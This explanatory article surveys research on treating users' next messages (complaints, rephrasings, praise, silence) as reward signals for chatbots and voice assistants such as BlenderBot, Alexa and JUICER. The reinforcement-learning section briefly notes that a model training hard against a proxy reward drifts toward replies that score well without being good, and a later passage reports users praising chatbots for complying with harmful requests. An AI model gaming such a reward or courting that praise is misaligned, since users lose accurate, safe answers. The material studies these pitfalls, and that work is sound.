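# Users' next messages as reward signals for deployed chatbots

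## What a user's next message can say about a chatbot's reply

People often react to a chatbot's replies without being asked. They thank it, correct it, rephrase their question, or leave. Companies log these conversations, and since at least 2019 researchers have tried to use the reactions to measure how good each reply was, and then to train chatbots on the result. The approach appeals largely because paid annotators are expensive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking users directly can disrupt the conversation. The reactions are already in the logs, and they come from the people who wanted the answers.

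Suppose a user asks a travel chatbot for direct trains from Leeds to York on Sunday morning. The chatbot lists three Saturday trains, and the user writes back, "Those are Saturday's times." Everything before the list is the conversation history, the list is the reply, and the complaint is the next user message. The user could have done other things instead, and researchers have studied most of them as signals.

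| Reaction | What the user might do here | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Closes the window | The reply was bad |
| Length | Writes "ok", or three sentences about the trip | Short is bad, long is good |
| Sentiment or emotion | "This is useless", or "Great, that saves my weekend" | Follows the mood |
| Rephrasing | "Leeds to York, this Sunday, before noon" | The reply was bad |
| Complaint or correction | "Those are Saturday's times" | The reply was bad |
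| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" | The reply was good |

The reply is equally wrong in every row. A user who doesn't notice the mistake may well send the message in the last row and only discover the error at the station.

All of these count as implicit feedback: evidence about quality from ordinary behaviour, which nobody asked the user to give. Explicit feedback is a rating, vote or written evaluation that someone did ask for, such as a click on a thumbs-up icon. (Usage varies. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, call a follow-up like "I don't like this movie" explicit, and keep "implicit" for hints such as a polite thank-you followed by a request for a different genre.)

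To use millions of such reactions, researchers need a rule that turns each one into a mark. In the BlenderBot experiment at Meta, Pang, Roller and colleagues (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, 2023) tried marking a reply "good" if the user's next message had at least 20 words, though they acknowledged that a long message might be a tirade. Such a mark is a proxy label, meaning it stands in for a judgement of quality that nobody has made. A reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and a reward model calculates this number for any reply. Reward models usually learn from explicit comparisons between replies, but they can also learn from proxy labels.

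### Judging a past reply, predicting a future reaction

One way researchers use a user's next message is to have a person or a model read it to assess the chatbot's previous reply. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), annotators listened to recordings of conversations with a voice system and were told to consider a user's frustration or rephrasing when they rated a turn. A model that does the same job is called a satisfaction classifier.

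A scorer has to work earlier, when the chatbot has a candidate reply and the user has seen nothing. It learns from old logs, where the reactions are known, and then predicts the reaction to a new reply. Write $c$ for the conversation history, $x$ for the reply, $u$ for the next user message and $y(u)$ for the proxy label, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". The judge assesses $x$ from $(c, x, u)$. The scorer gets only $(c, x)$ and estimates

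$$r(c,x) \approx P\big(y(u)=1 \mid c, x\big),$$

the chance that a user in this position would react well. *What is wrong with you?* (2022) describes a scorer of this kind that learns from the sentiment of next messages, so that it needs no human quality labels.

The user often knows something that the conversation so far does not contain. A judge who reads the user's next message, "Those are Saturday's times", learns that the reply failed. A scorer that doesn't see that message would have to detect that the timetable was the wrong one. Evidence that judges do better with the next message is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will do well.

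### Rating replies with and without the next message

*Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) compared ratings of replies made with and without seeing the next message. It used 30 exchanges from each of four collections. DSTC-1 comes from a telephone line for bus information and DSTC-2 from a restaurant-finding system. Daily Dialog and Switchboard contain conversations between people, so the "system reply" there is one person's answer to another. Four raters, who were the paper's own authors, scored each reply from 1 to 5 under two conditions. In one, they saw the history and the reply and gave their own opinion of whether the reply was useful and fitted the conversation. In the other, they also saw the next message and rated the reply as they thought the user would.

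The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa, $\kappa = (\bar P - \bar P_e)/(1 - \bar P_e)$, where $\bar P$ is the observed agreement between raters and $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

| Collection | Kappa without next message | Kappa with next message |
|---|---|---|
| DSTC-1 (bus information) | 0.359 | 0.616 |
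| DSTC-2 (restaurant search) | 0.487 | 0.593 |
| Daily Dialog (everyday conversation) | 0.196 | 0.287 |
| Switchboard (telephone conversation) | 0.172 | 0.348 |

Agreement rose in all four collections when raters could see the user's next message, though it stayed low in the two collections of human conversation. In 46.3% of cases, a rater gave the same score with and without the next message. The score without it was higher in 35.0% of cases and lower in 18.6%, so raters who could not see the user's reaction overestimated quality nearly twice as often as they underestimated it.

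One of the underestimates shows the benefit. When the system asked a caller to the bus line where they wanted to leave from, the caller said "eight". The system answered with a sample phrase the caller could use, and the raters gave this clumsy reply a 2. Then the caller named a street, Bigelow Boulevard, which was what the system needed, and the score rose to 5.

The overestimates are less convincing. In the example that Eskenazi and colleagues print, someone asks how hard a climb will be, hears that it is very difficult because there are few holds, and then asks, "What did you do last week?" The raters' score fell from 5 to 3. Eskenazi and colleagues took the question as a loss of interest, but it could just as well be an ordinary change of subject. On the second scale, a 3 also covered cases where the rater could not tell what the user thought, so any good reply followed by a noncommittal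 message would fall from 5 to 3 and count as overestimated. They do not report how much of the 35.0% arose this way. Raters also answered different questions in the two conditions, and it is probably easier to tell what a person thought of an answer from their next sentence than to judge the answer's quality. Some of the extra agreement must come from that. No user in the study confirmed the raters' reading.

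Siro and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with crowdworkers, on 100 turns from conversations about film recommendations. Different workers rated the replies with and without the follow-up, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median usefulness rating was 70 without the follow-up and 56 with it, which fits the overestimation that Eskenazi and colleagues reported. Agreement did not follow the same pattern. Kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.57 for relevance and from 0.59 to 0.56 for usefulness, and it rose only for the quality of explanations, from 0.24 to 0.28. With the follow-up, the crowdworkers' usefulness ratings matched two experts' ratings of user satisfaction more closely (a rank correlation of 0.66, up from 0.55), but the match for relevance got slightly worse. So the next message seems to help raters judge whether the user got what they wanted, but to do little to help them judge whether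 the reply was on topic.

Eskenazi and colleagues also trained simple models to predict how raters had scored 1,250 exchanges from the bus line on a five-point scale. The raters had read the user's next message before scoring, and the models used only counts of words and word pairs. With the history and the reply, which is all that a scorer has, the model predicted the exact score 54.6% of the time, with an average error of 1.08 points. With the next message alone, it was right 60.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.81, and with the reply and the next message together, 65.8% of the time, with an average error of 0.67. The comparison favors the next message because the raters based their scores on it, and a modern language model would get far more out of the history than word counts can. Still, the drop from 65.8% to 54.6% gives a first idea of how much accuracy is lost by judging a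 reply before the user has reacted.

A user's message may point out faults that even a strong language model would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model repair faulty replies twice, once with the user's complaint and once without, and kept the cases where only the repair made with the complaint worked. A judge model then compared the two repairs without seeing the complaint. On errors that the researchers had planted, the judge preferred the fixed version in 80.9% of cases when a small model had made the repairs, but in only 54.6% when the repairing model was closer to the judge's own ability. On real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. The planted errors are the firmer evidence, because on the real conversations human annotators agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24) with the model that decided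 which repairs had worked.

### From a score to different behaviour

The simplest way to use a scorer's ratings is sample-and-rerank, which doesn't change the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, 20 in the BlenderBot experiment, and the user sees only the one the scorer ranks highest. This method can only select from replies the chatbot could already write.

Other methods change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example replies word by word. Developers can use users' next messages to select these examples, keeping the replies that users praised, or to guide the writing of better ones. Liu and colleagues gave a stronger model the user's complaint and had it rewrite the failed reply.

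Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, two replies to the same context with one marked as better, so that it learns to favour the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) points out that this training works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid, which fine-tuning on good examples does not. Chat logs normally contain only one reply to each message, but the chatbot's next attempt after a complaint can serve as the second. Using it this way relies on an assumption that *UPSHIFT* (2026) states as an inequality. If the user's message carries feedback, the reply after it should, on average, satisfy the original request better than the reply before it. The assumption can fail in individual conversations, for instance when the model misunderstands the complaint.

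In reinforcement learning the model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely, over many rounds. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and that a model which trains hard against it will drift towards replies that score well without being good. The usual defence is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

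$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their replies differ, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Logged conversations add another difficulty because they often come from a different model, which makes them off-policy data. As the new model's replies change, the scorer has to predict reactions to replies unlike any in the logs.

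### Where the signal misleads

Each of these methods pushes the chatbot towards whatever earns a good mark, including the cases where the mark is wrong.

Users often change the subject or move on to the next step of a task instead of reacting to the reply. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that explained how to write a search function, after which the user pasted in an unrelated line of code. A language model that saw both messages interpreted the jump as dissatisfaction, but the user had reported none. Some complaints are real but reflect only that user's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards adds that it should be vegan. They had a model classify negative reactions from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% contained feedback that should apply to everyone who asks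 the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) addresses this problem in its annotation scheme for coding assistants by recording separately whether the user approved and whether the user's judgment was fair.

Silence is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an event such as copying a reply as the joint result of what a user prefers and whether the user does anything to show it. The same distinction applies to next messages. If 60 of 100 replies please their users, 40 do not, and half of the users in each group leave without a word, then 30 of the 50 unanswered replies were good, the same 60% as overall. A rule that marks silence as "bad" would be wrong about most of them. Silence is informative only to the extent that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave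 at different rates, and the log alone is not enough to determine those rates. A next message that doesn't mention the reply is similarly hard to interpret because, as Saito and colleagues note, people do not always put what they feel into the text.

Users are sometimes pleased by a reply that is wrong or harmful. Liu and colleagues looked at the requests behind praised replies in two large collections of chatbot logs and found them slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request, and in one collection, from a site where visitors test chatbots against each other, many were encouraging it to continue with harmful tasks. Users may also accept a wrong reply because they don't care about the result. Eskenazi and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a paid tester asks the restaurant system for Eritrean food, hears it confirm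 "any kind of food", and says yes, presumably because the tester isn't really looking for a restaurant. The user's next message can mislead a human judge too. In the film study by Siro and colleagues, workers tended to give high relevance scores to recommendations that missed the request if the user had accepted them.

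## Rephrased requests as error signals in voice assistants

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa mostly take short commands, such as to play a song or give the weather. One component turns the speech into text, another works out what the user wants, and others carry out the request and answer. Any of them can fail, and developers have to find the failures among millions of logged exchanges. Researchers at Yahoo Japan searched users' next messages for praise and complaints. Amazon's engineers looked for rephrased requests, which can signal an error and also show what the user wanted.

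### Finding failed exchanges from praise and complaints

Hashimoto and Sassano (2018), in *Detecting Absurd Conversations from Intelligent Assistant Logs by Exploiting User Feedback Utterances*, built a detector for exchanges in which the assistant's reply made no sense. Their short Japanese paper on the same work, *対話システムログから不自然な会話を検出する* (2018), used about five years of logs from Yahoo Japan's assistant. Thanks, praise, delight and signs of understanding counted as favourable reactions. Disappointment, incomprehension, contempt and boredom counted as unfavourable, as did threats to uninstall the app. Rephrasings counted as neither. Crowdworkers sorted about 40,000 messages, and Hashimoto and Sassano added reactions they had found themselves. The final list had 8,988 favourable and 11,316 unfavourable reactions.

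Only about 12% of user messages were reactions of this kind, so a rule that detects complaints misses most failures. Reactions are also ambiguous. A user may say "don't be silly" to a joke that worked, or thank the assistant for a kind reply that doesn't answer their question.

To deal with the ambiguity, Hashimoto and Sassano had crowdworkers label exchanges (one request and its reply) as natural or unnatural, then looked up the users' reactions in the log. They used these pairs to train a small text classifier that scores how clearly a reaction points to a failure. "This isn't a conversation" scored 0.79 and "you're clever" scored −0.78. They then collected from the log the 50,000 exchanges whose reactions pointed most clearly to failure and the 50,000 whose reactions pointed most clearly to success, and trained a second classifier to tell the two groups apart from the request and reply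 alone. This classifier can therefore judge exchanges that drew no reaction. It also takes the inputs needed to score new replies, but it was only used on past ones.

Crowdworkers labelled the 4,935 exchanges in the test set, 37% of them as unnatural. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that were unnatural, recall is the share of unnatural exchanges that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

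| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints minus praise, simply counted | 0.369 | 0.380 | 0.374 |
| Classifier trained on about 12,500 hand-labelled exchanges | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| Full method without the scoring of reactions | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.619 |
| Full method | 0.716 | 0.691 | 0.703 |
| Full method plus the hand-labelled exchanges | 0.751 | 0.687 | 0.718 |

The simple count is a poor baseline. Its cut-off, chosen on separate tuning data, was −80, so it flagged any exchange with a reaction unless praise outnumbered complaints by about 80. The comparison with hand labels is more informative. The automatically collected examples did better than the hand-labeled ones, probably because there were eight times as many.

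The detector's performance also varied widely between topics, which the overall F1 does not show. In a test with less training data, F1 was about 0.77 on small talk, where two thirds of the exchanges were failures. On web searches, only about 22% of the flagged exchanges were real failures. On weather requests, the detector found 3 of roughly 80 failures.

When a user asked for a proverb, got one, and then asked what it meant, the classifier mistakenly marked the exchange as a failure, because such a question can look like a complaint. The classifier also had no knowledge of places, so it marked an exchange as successful when a user asked for the weather in Rio de Janeiro and heard the forecast for Sendai.

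### Similar requests after a good answer

Rephrased requests are also hard to recognise. For *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) had a developer of a commercial assistant examine 1,000 pairs of consecutive requests to it that were similar in wording but not identical. In 38.7% of the pairs nothing had gone wrong, as when a user asked for today's weather and then tomorrow's, or turned Wi-Fi on and then off. Speech recognition had failed in 31.7%, and the assistant had misunderstood correctly recognised words in 17.3%.

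Timing alone also seems to be a poor way to identify rephrased requests. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning for Natural Language Understanding by Optimizing Diversity* (2019), researchers selected 9,100 pairs of requests by the time between them, and annotators judged only about a third of the pairs to be paraphrases.

### How Alexa learned from chains of requests

In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues reduced this noise by pooling three months of logs from millions of Alexa customers. They split each customer's log into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. They then replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, so different wordings with the same meaning count together. For example, "play despicable me" becomes a music request, with the intent to play something and "despicable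 me" as the album name.

A session counts as a failure if the user cuts Alexa off with "stop" or a similar command, or leaves after Alexa has failed to handle the request. Every other session counts as a success. The sessions together form an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which users move from one request to another with fixed probabilities until they reach one of two end states, failure or success. The probability of moving from request $i$ to request $j$ is $c(i,j)/Z_i$, where $c(i,j)$ is the number of times $j$ directly follows $i$ and $Z_i$ is the number of times $i$ occurs.

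Suppose the logs contain these invented counts for four requests, with each row showing what happened next:

| Request | "play imagine dragons" | "play magic dragons" | "play pop music" | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "play maj and dragons" | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| "play magic dragons" | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| "play imagine dragons" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
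| "play pop music" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Alexa has misheard the band's name in the top row. For a failed request $s$, the model gives every possible replacement $t$ the score

$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P^{(n)}(t \mid s),$$

where $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability of being at $t$ exactly $n$ steps after $s$. The score is the chance that a user who starts with $s$ ends up satisfied with $t$ as the last request.

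Of the users who start with "play maj and dragons", 40% go straight to "play imagine dragons". Another 20% try "magic dragons", and 80% of those then reach "play imagine dragons". The total share who reach it is $0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.56$, and since the request succeeds 90% of the time, its score is $0.56 \times 0.90 = 0.504$. "Play pop music" scores $0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08$, and leaving the request unchanged scores 0.05. The model picks "play imagine dragons" and stores the pair in a database. The next time Alexa receives "play maj and dragons", it looks up the replacement and acts on it without asking the user to confirm. If the original request has the highest score, Alexa doesn't change it.

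### Offline and live results

Ponnusamy and colleagues first had annotators judge 5,679 pairs of a request and its rewrite, and the annotators rated 93.4% of the rewrites accurate. Rewrites that improved the customer's experience outnumbered those that worsened it by 12.0 to 1. A neural network trained on individual rephrasings, without the pooled counts, was accurate on 55.2% of the same requests. This test favours the Markov model because it contained only requests that model had rewritten.

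In a live comparison lasting more than two weeks, the defect rate was more than 30% lower for requests with rewriting than for requests without it. Three months after launch, the ratio of better to worse rewrites was 11.8, close to the offline figure.

The two ratios measure slightly different things. People judged the offline pairs, but a separate model detects defects in live traffic from the user's request and Alexa's response. Neither method involved asking customers whether they got what they wanted. The live ratio also counts only rewrites that differed significantly from no rewriting. Before any rewrite went live, a filter removed those with significantly higher defect rates than the original request, so the filter must account for some of the high ratio.

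### When rewrites change the logs

Later work at Amazon found a fault in this design. A rewriting system that retrains every day learns from logs that its own rewrites have changed. Suppose the Imagine Dragons rewrite is live and 90 out of 100 users who say "play maj and dragons" are now satisfied. If the model does not account for the rewrite, the request appears to succeed as spoken. The model drops the rewrite, the failures return, users start rephrasing again, and the model learns the rewrite a second time.

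Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) describe this cycle in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*. They also show that the obvious fix, having the model treat each rewrite as though the user had said it, causes the opposite error, because a bad rewrite then counts against a good request. In their example, "play la da dee" works until the system changes it to "play lady" and the user has to ask again.

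Their new model weights each rewrite separately. It estimates the probability $\alpha$ that the request does better with the rewrite than without it, and reduces the weight if the user's next request closely resembles the rewrite, since the user is probably still trying to get the same thing. As both models were retrained on new feedback, the old one got worse at choosing rewrites and the new one improved. In a live test of nearly six weeks in six languages, the new model reduced defects by between 22.7% (German) and 31.2% (French) compared with the old one.

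These results show that rephrasings can improve a deployed assistant, and that the 2019 model could not keep learning from them without help. The results depend heavily on the model that rates the quality of exchanges. It supplies the evidence for $\alpha$ and helped to label the offline test set, so its mistakes can affect both the rewrites and their evaluation. Ponnusamy and colleagues also warn that when a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, overturning it may take about as much negative feedback as the positive feedback it had already gathered, and many customers would get the wrong result in the meantime. They rely on faster outside checks to limit the harm.

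### Rephrasings as training data

Other Amazon teams used rephrasings to retrain the component that interprets requests. When a failed request is followed by a successful rephrasing, *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the interpretation of the rephrasing as the correct one for the original. In a side-by-side evaluation on 2,000 requests, the retrained system's interpretation was better in 367 cases, worse in 196 and equally good in 1,412. The gains were concentrated in a few areas, such as factual questions, and in five of the ten areas the difference was not statistically significant.

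Falke, Boese and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations*, saw less improvement from a similar method in German, Italian and Hindi. Overall error rates hardly changed, ranging from 0.01% lower in German to 0.53% higher in Hindi. Errors fell by 2.9% on German requests that occurred two or three times in the test data. But on requests that occurred only once, which made up about 40% of the test data, the error rate rose slightly in all three languages.

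They also tried adding the user's next message to their failure detector, but it did not help. Eskenazi and colleagues had found it useful for a similar task. The most useful inputs were status codes from the components that carry out requests. Removing them lowered the detector's F1 in German from 67.2 to 56.2. An assistant that cannot find a song returns an error, so its developers often don't need the user to tell them something went wrong.

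### Changed minds, deliberate repeats and silence

Pooling removes many of the accidental pairs that Sano and colleagues found, but it fails when many users change their minds in the same way. If 55 of the 100 users in the example had given up on the band and asked for pop music, while only 10 went straight to "play imagine dragons" and 5 tried "magic dragons", pop music would score 0.44 and Imagine Dragons 0.126. Alexa would then play pop music to people who wanted the band. Ponnusamy and colleagues report a real error like this, in which "play carter five by lil wayne" became "play carter four by lil wayne". They suspect the original request had often failed for a while and users had settled for something similar. They found such errors hard to detect, since a changed song or artist name is often the right correction.

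Deliberate repeats do less harm under the formula. If users say "turn it up" 100 times, and it is followed by another "turn it up" 50 times, by success 45 times and by failure 5 times, then a user who starts with this request makes it twice on average. Its score is $2 \times 0.45 = 0.90$, which gives no reason to rewrite it. Repeats cause more trouble for a detector that compares only two messages. Falke and colleagues point out that "set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6" have nearly identical wording but are different requests.

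When users give up instead of rephrasing, the model has no better wording to learn from. In the data from Sano and colleagues, unsupported actions made up only 1.4% of the errors behind rephrasings, compared with 14% of all errors in an earlier study of an assistant. They conclude that users tend to stop trying when they hear that something is impossible, though the two studies may also have covered different products. Alexa's model records a failure when a user leaves after an error message, but if Alexa plays the wrong song and the user lets it run, the session counts as a success. According to *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), confirming that a user was satisfied often takes a task-specific signal, such as 30 seconds of playback.

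### A corrected request is not a reward

Alexa's rewriting system produces a better version of the user's request, using words other users have already said, and the rest of Alexa handles it as usual. The system does not score the reply. A chatbot choosing between two explanations of a tax rule needs such a score, which a corrected request would not supply.

The method also needs many people to make the same request. Falke and colleagues kept a training example only if the request had occurred at least 10 times, and Ponnusamy and colleagues say that their model struggles with rare or highly personal requests. If someone asks a chatbot to shorten a cover letter and then asks again in other words, they are probably unhappy with the result, but nobody else has sent that letter. Researchers studying logs from language-model assistants treat a rephrasing as one type of complaint about the previous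 reply and do not try to find a better wording for the request.

Hashimoto and Sassano's detector suits chatbots better because it scores the request and the reply together. But it learned only to separate sensible replies from senseless ones, and it did worst on weather and web searches, where failures were rare.

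## Facebook's self-feeding chatbot and JUICER

Hashimoto and Sassano found bad exchanges in their logs but did not use them to improve the assistant. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook described a chatbot they had built to learn from such exchanges. They called it self-feeding because it collects training examples from its own conversations. After each reply, it estimates from the user's next message whether the user is satisfied. It learns to imitate the message if the user seems satisfied, and otherwise asks what it should have said.

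Three years later, a team at the same company, by then renamed Meta, presented JUICER in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). JUICER uses the user's complaint to write a better version of the failed reply. Both teams trained on conversations with paid crowdworkers. When Shi and colleagues tried their satisfaction classifier on conversations with the public, the next user message helped it much less.

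### From a next message to a training example

The self-feeding chatbot makes small talk. It learned from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which two crowdworkers get to know each other. It picks each reply from 127,712 lines that people wrote in those conversations, rather than composing its own.

To teach the chatbot to recognise an unhappy user, Hancock and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with an early version and rate each of its replies from 1 to 5 as they responded. They counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to separate the groups more clearly. The main experiments used only 1,000 of these ratings to train the satisfaction classifier.

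The classifier reads the reply $x$ and the next user message $u$ and returns an estimate of satisfaction, $\hat s$, between 0 and 1. With $c$ again standing for the conversation history, the chatbot then follows one of two rules:

$$\hat s(x,u) > 0.5:\quad \text{learn to say } u \text{ after } (c,x)$$

$$\hat s(x,u) < 0.5:\quad \text{ask for feedback } f \text{ and learn to predict } f \text{ after } c$$

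In one conversation, a worker said they were studying law, and the chatbot answered that its five children and husband all spoke Spanish as well. The worker objected that they had never mentioned speaking Spanish. The chatbot apologised and asked what it could have said, and the worker suggested talking about their college courses. The chatbot therefore uses the implicit feedback in the next message only to decide when to ask for explicit feedback, such as the worker's suggestion.

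Hancock and colleagues collected 60,000 training examples of each kind and did not clean them. In a sample of 200 answers to the chatbot's question, 53% were lines it could have used word for word. The rest were suggestions, lists of options, or instructions such as "tell me why your mom is baking bread". The chatbot therefore learns to predict this feedback as a separate task, with a marker separating it from ordinary replies.

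The "users" were crowdworkers rather than members of the public, and they were told to talk as they would to someone they had just met.

### Recognising an unhappy user

Hancock and colleagues compared the classifier with two simpler ways to detect a mistake. One used six text patterns for common complaints, such as "makes no sense" or "what do you mean?". The other predicted a mistake when the chatbot had little confidence in its best reply or when its two best replies scored almost the same.

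| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the best reply | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Small gap between the two best replies | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Complaint patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 training examples | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 40,000 training examples | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The patterns were usually right when they matched, but they missed almost three quarters of the dissatisfied users. Hashimoto and Sassano's list of reactions had a similar coverage problem. Flagging replies the chatbot was uncertain about worked little better than flagging everything. When Hancock and colleagues required at least half of the flags to be correct, this method caught only 4% of the failures. A chatbot can be unsure simply because there are several good answers, as when someone asks whether it likes seafood.

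The classifier has an advantage in the comparison with uncertainty because only the classifier sees the user's reaction. Its labels are also unusually good, since the person who wrote the message gave the rating.

The discarded 2s probably include many of the hardest cases. When one worker asked whether the chatbot owned a car, it said that it only drove Toyotas. The worker rated this 2 but showed no disappointment in the next message, asking amiably about the fastest it had ever driven. In another conversation, the chatbot mentioned watching *The Wizard of Oz*, and the worker replied by asking whether it liked to swim. Eskenazi and colleagues took a similar change of subject as a loss of interest, but this worker rated the chatbot's message 5.

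### What the chatbot gained

The test measured how often the model, given 20 candidate lines, picked the one a person had said next. The other 19 were chosen at random. Hancock and colleagues started with either a small part of PersonaChat or all of it, then added the new examples.

| Added examples | Accuracy starting from 20,000 human examples | Accuracy starting from 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
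| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 feedback answers | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

With the small starting set, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Adding another 40,000 examples of people talking to each other instead raised accuracy to 39.1%, slightly less than the 120,000 new examples did. With the full set, the gain shrank to 1.6 points but was still statistically significant.

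Little of this gain came from knowing which users were satisfied. When Hancock and colleagues left in the messages from dissatisfied users, accuracy with the small set fell by 1.2 points, to about 34.2%. That is still well above the starting 30.3%, so most of the gain came from having more human text. With the full set, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, to slightly below its starting point, but such differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

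The classifier was more useful for deciding when to ask users for feedback. On average, 20,000 feedback answers helped about as much as 60,000 imitated messages, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the chatbot had just made. Feedback on a recently retrained model also helped slightly more, and retraining halfway through the collection added 0.4 points.

All these gains are in picking the right line from a list. Hancock and colleagues report no ratings from people who talked to the retrained chatbot. With 10,000 candidates instead of 20, which is closer to the number the chatbot chooses from in conversation, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 2.0% with the small set and from 2.5% to 2.8% with the full set.

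### Imitating the user instead of the chatbot

Besides training the chatbot on its users' messages, Hancock and colleagues tried training it on its own replies, which made it less accurate. Adding about 33,000 of these replies to the small training set cut accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. Adding only the replies that the classifier had approved cut it to 22.7%. Even with the full training set, adding approved replies lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%.

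A model that trains on its own output can reinforce its mistakes, and the classifier could not identify enough very good replies to prevent this. Even with more than 34,000 training examples, and when it had to find only a tenth of the replies rated 5, at most 70% of those it selected had earned that rating. Hancock and colleagues explain that complaints resemble one another, since most of them express confusion or ask for clarification. A satisfied user just carries on talking, so recognising a good reply requires a model of what a suitable reply looks like, which is what the chatbot is being trained to learn.

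Imitating users makes sense only when the chatbot and the user have the same role, as in small talk, where either could say the other's lines. A travel chatbot that imitated its users would learn to ask for trains to York instead of finding them. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may not work when the chatbot's role differs from the user's, but they expect the feedback answers to remain useful.

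Imitation did work with real users in a game. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots on messages from players of a medieval fantasy role-playing game. Over 13,000 players took part, and the models got better at choosing replies with each round of new data. The players had chosen to play, and the game scored how well they stayed in character.

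The results were different for BlenderBot 3, a general chatbot that Meta opened to the public in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) added all the users' messages to the training data of a smaller version. The share of its replies that a reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. Adding the chatbot's own messages instead raised the share to 84.2%.

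By then the chatbot often wrote better messages than its users. Crowdworkers judged 83.1% of its messages good, compared with 66.3% of the users', and 1.1% of its messages inappropriate, compared with 10.3% of the users'. The test measured only how well the model wrote the chatbot's side, which may also have put the users' messages at a disadvantage. Hancock and colleagues' advice to imitate the user therefore seems to depend on having a weak chatbot and cooperative users.

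### JUICER and the FITS conversations

JUICER addresses a shortage of user ratings. On the public BlenderBot 3 site, fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Shi and colleagues reasoned that users would more often use their next message to explain what was wrong, so a classifier that reads this message could fill in the missing labels.

The researchers trained and tested JUICER on FITS, a set of conversations with chatbots that search the internet. To collect FITS, Xu, Ung and colleagues (*Learning New Skills after Deployment*, 2022) had crowdworkers pick a task, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau, and ask a chatbot for help with it. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it was not, they wrote what was wrong, chose what would have improved it (a better search query, better use of the results or something else) and supplied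 the improvement. The conversation then continued from the improved version, so that a poor chatbot did not get stuck.

To imitate a deployment with few ratings, Shi and colleagues kept the ratings and corrections for 20% of about 39,000 replies and hid the rest. They kept all the written complaints, since these are part of the conversation. One version of the classifier read the conversation and the reply, while another also read the next user message. Neither had been trained on public data. They tested both on 923 BlenderBot 3 replies that crowdworkers had labelled, taken from 81 public conversations.

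Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good replies and the share of bad replies that the classifier identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Test data | Balanced accuracy without next message | Balanced accuracy with next message | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | 74.53% | 95.76% | 85.38 | 97.83 |
| FITS, new topics | 71.46% | 96.74% | 83.25 | 98.34 |
| Public BlenderBot 3 conversations | 56.60% | 59.73% | 64.77 | 71.24 |

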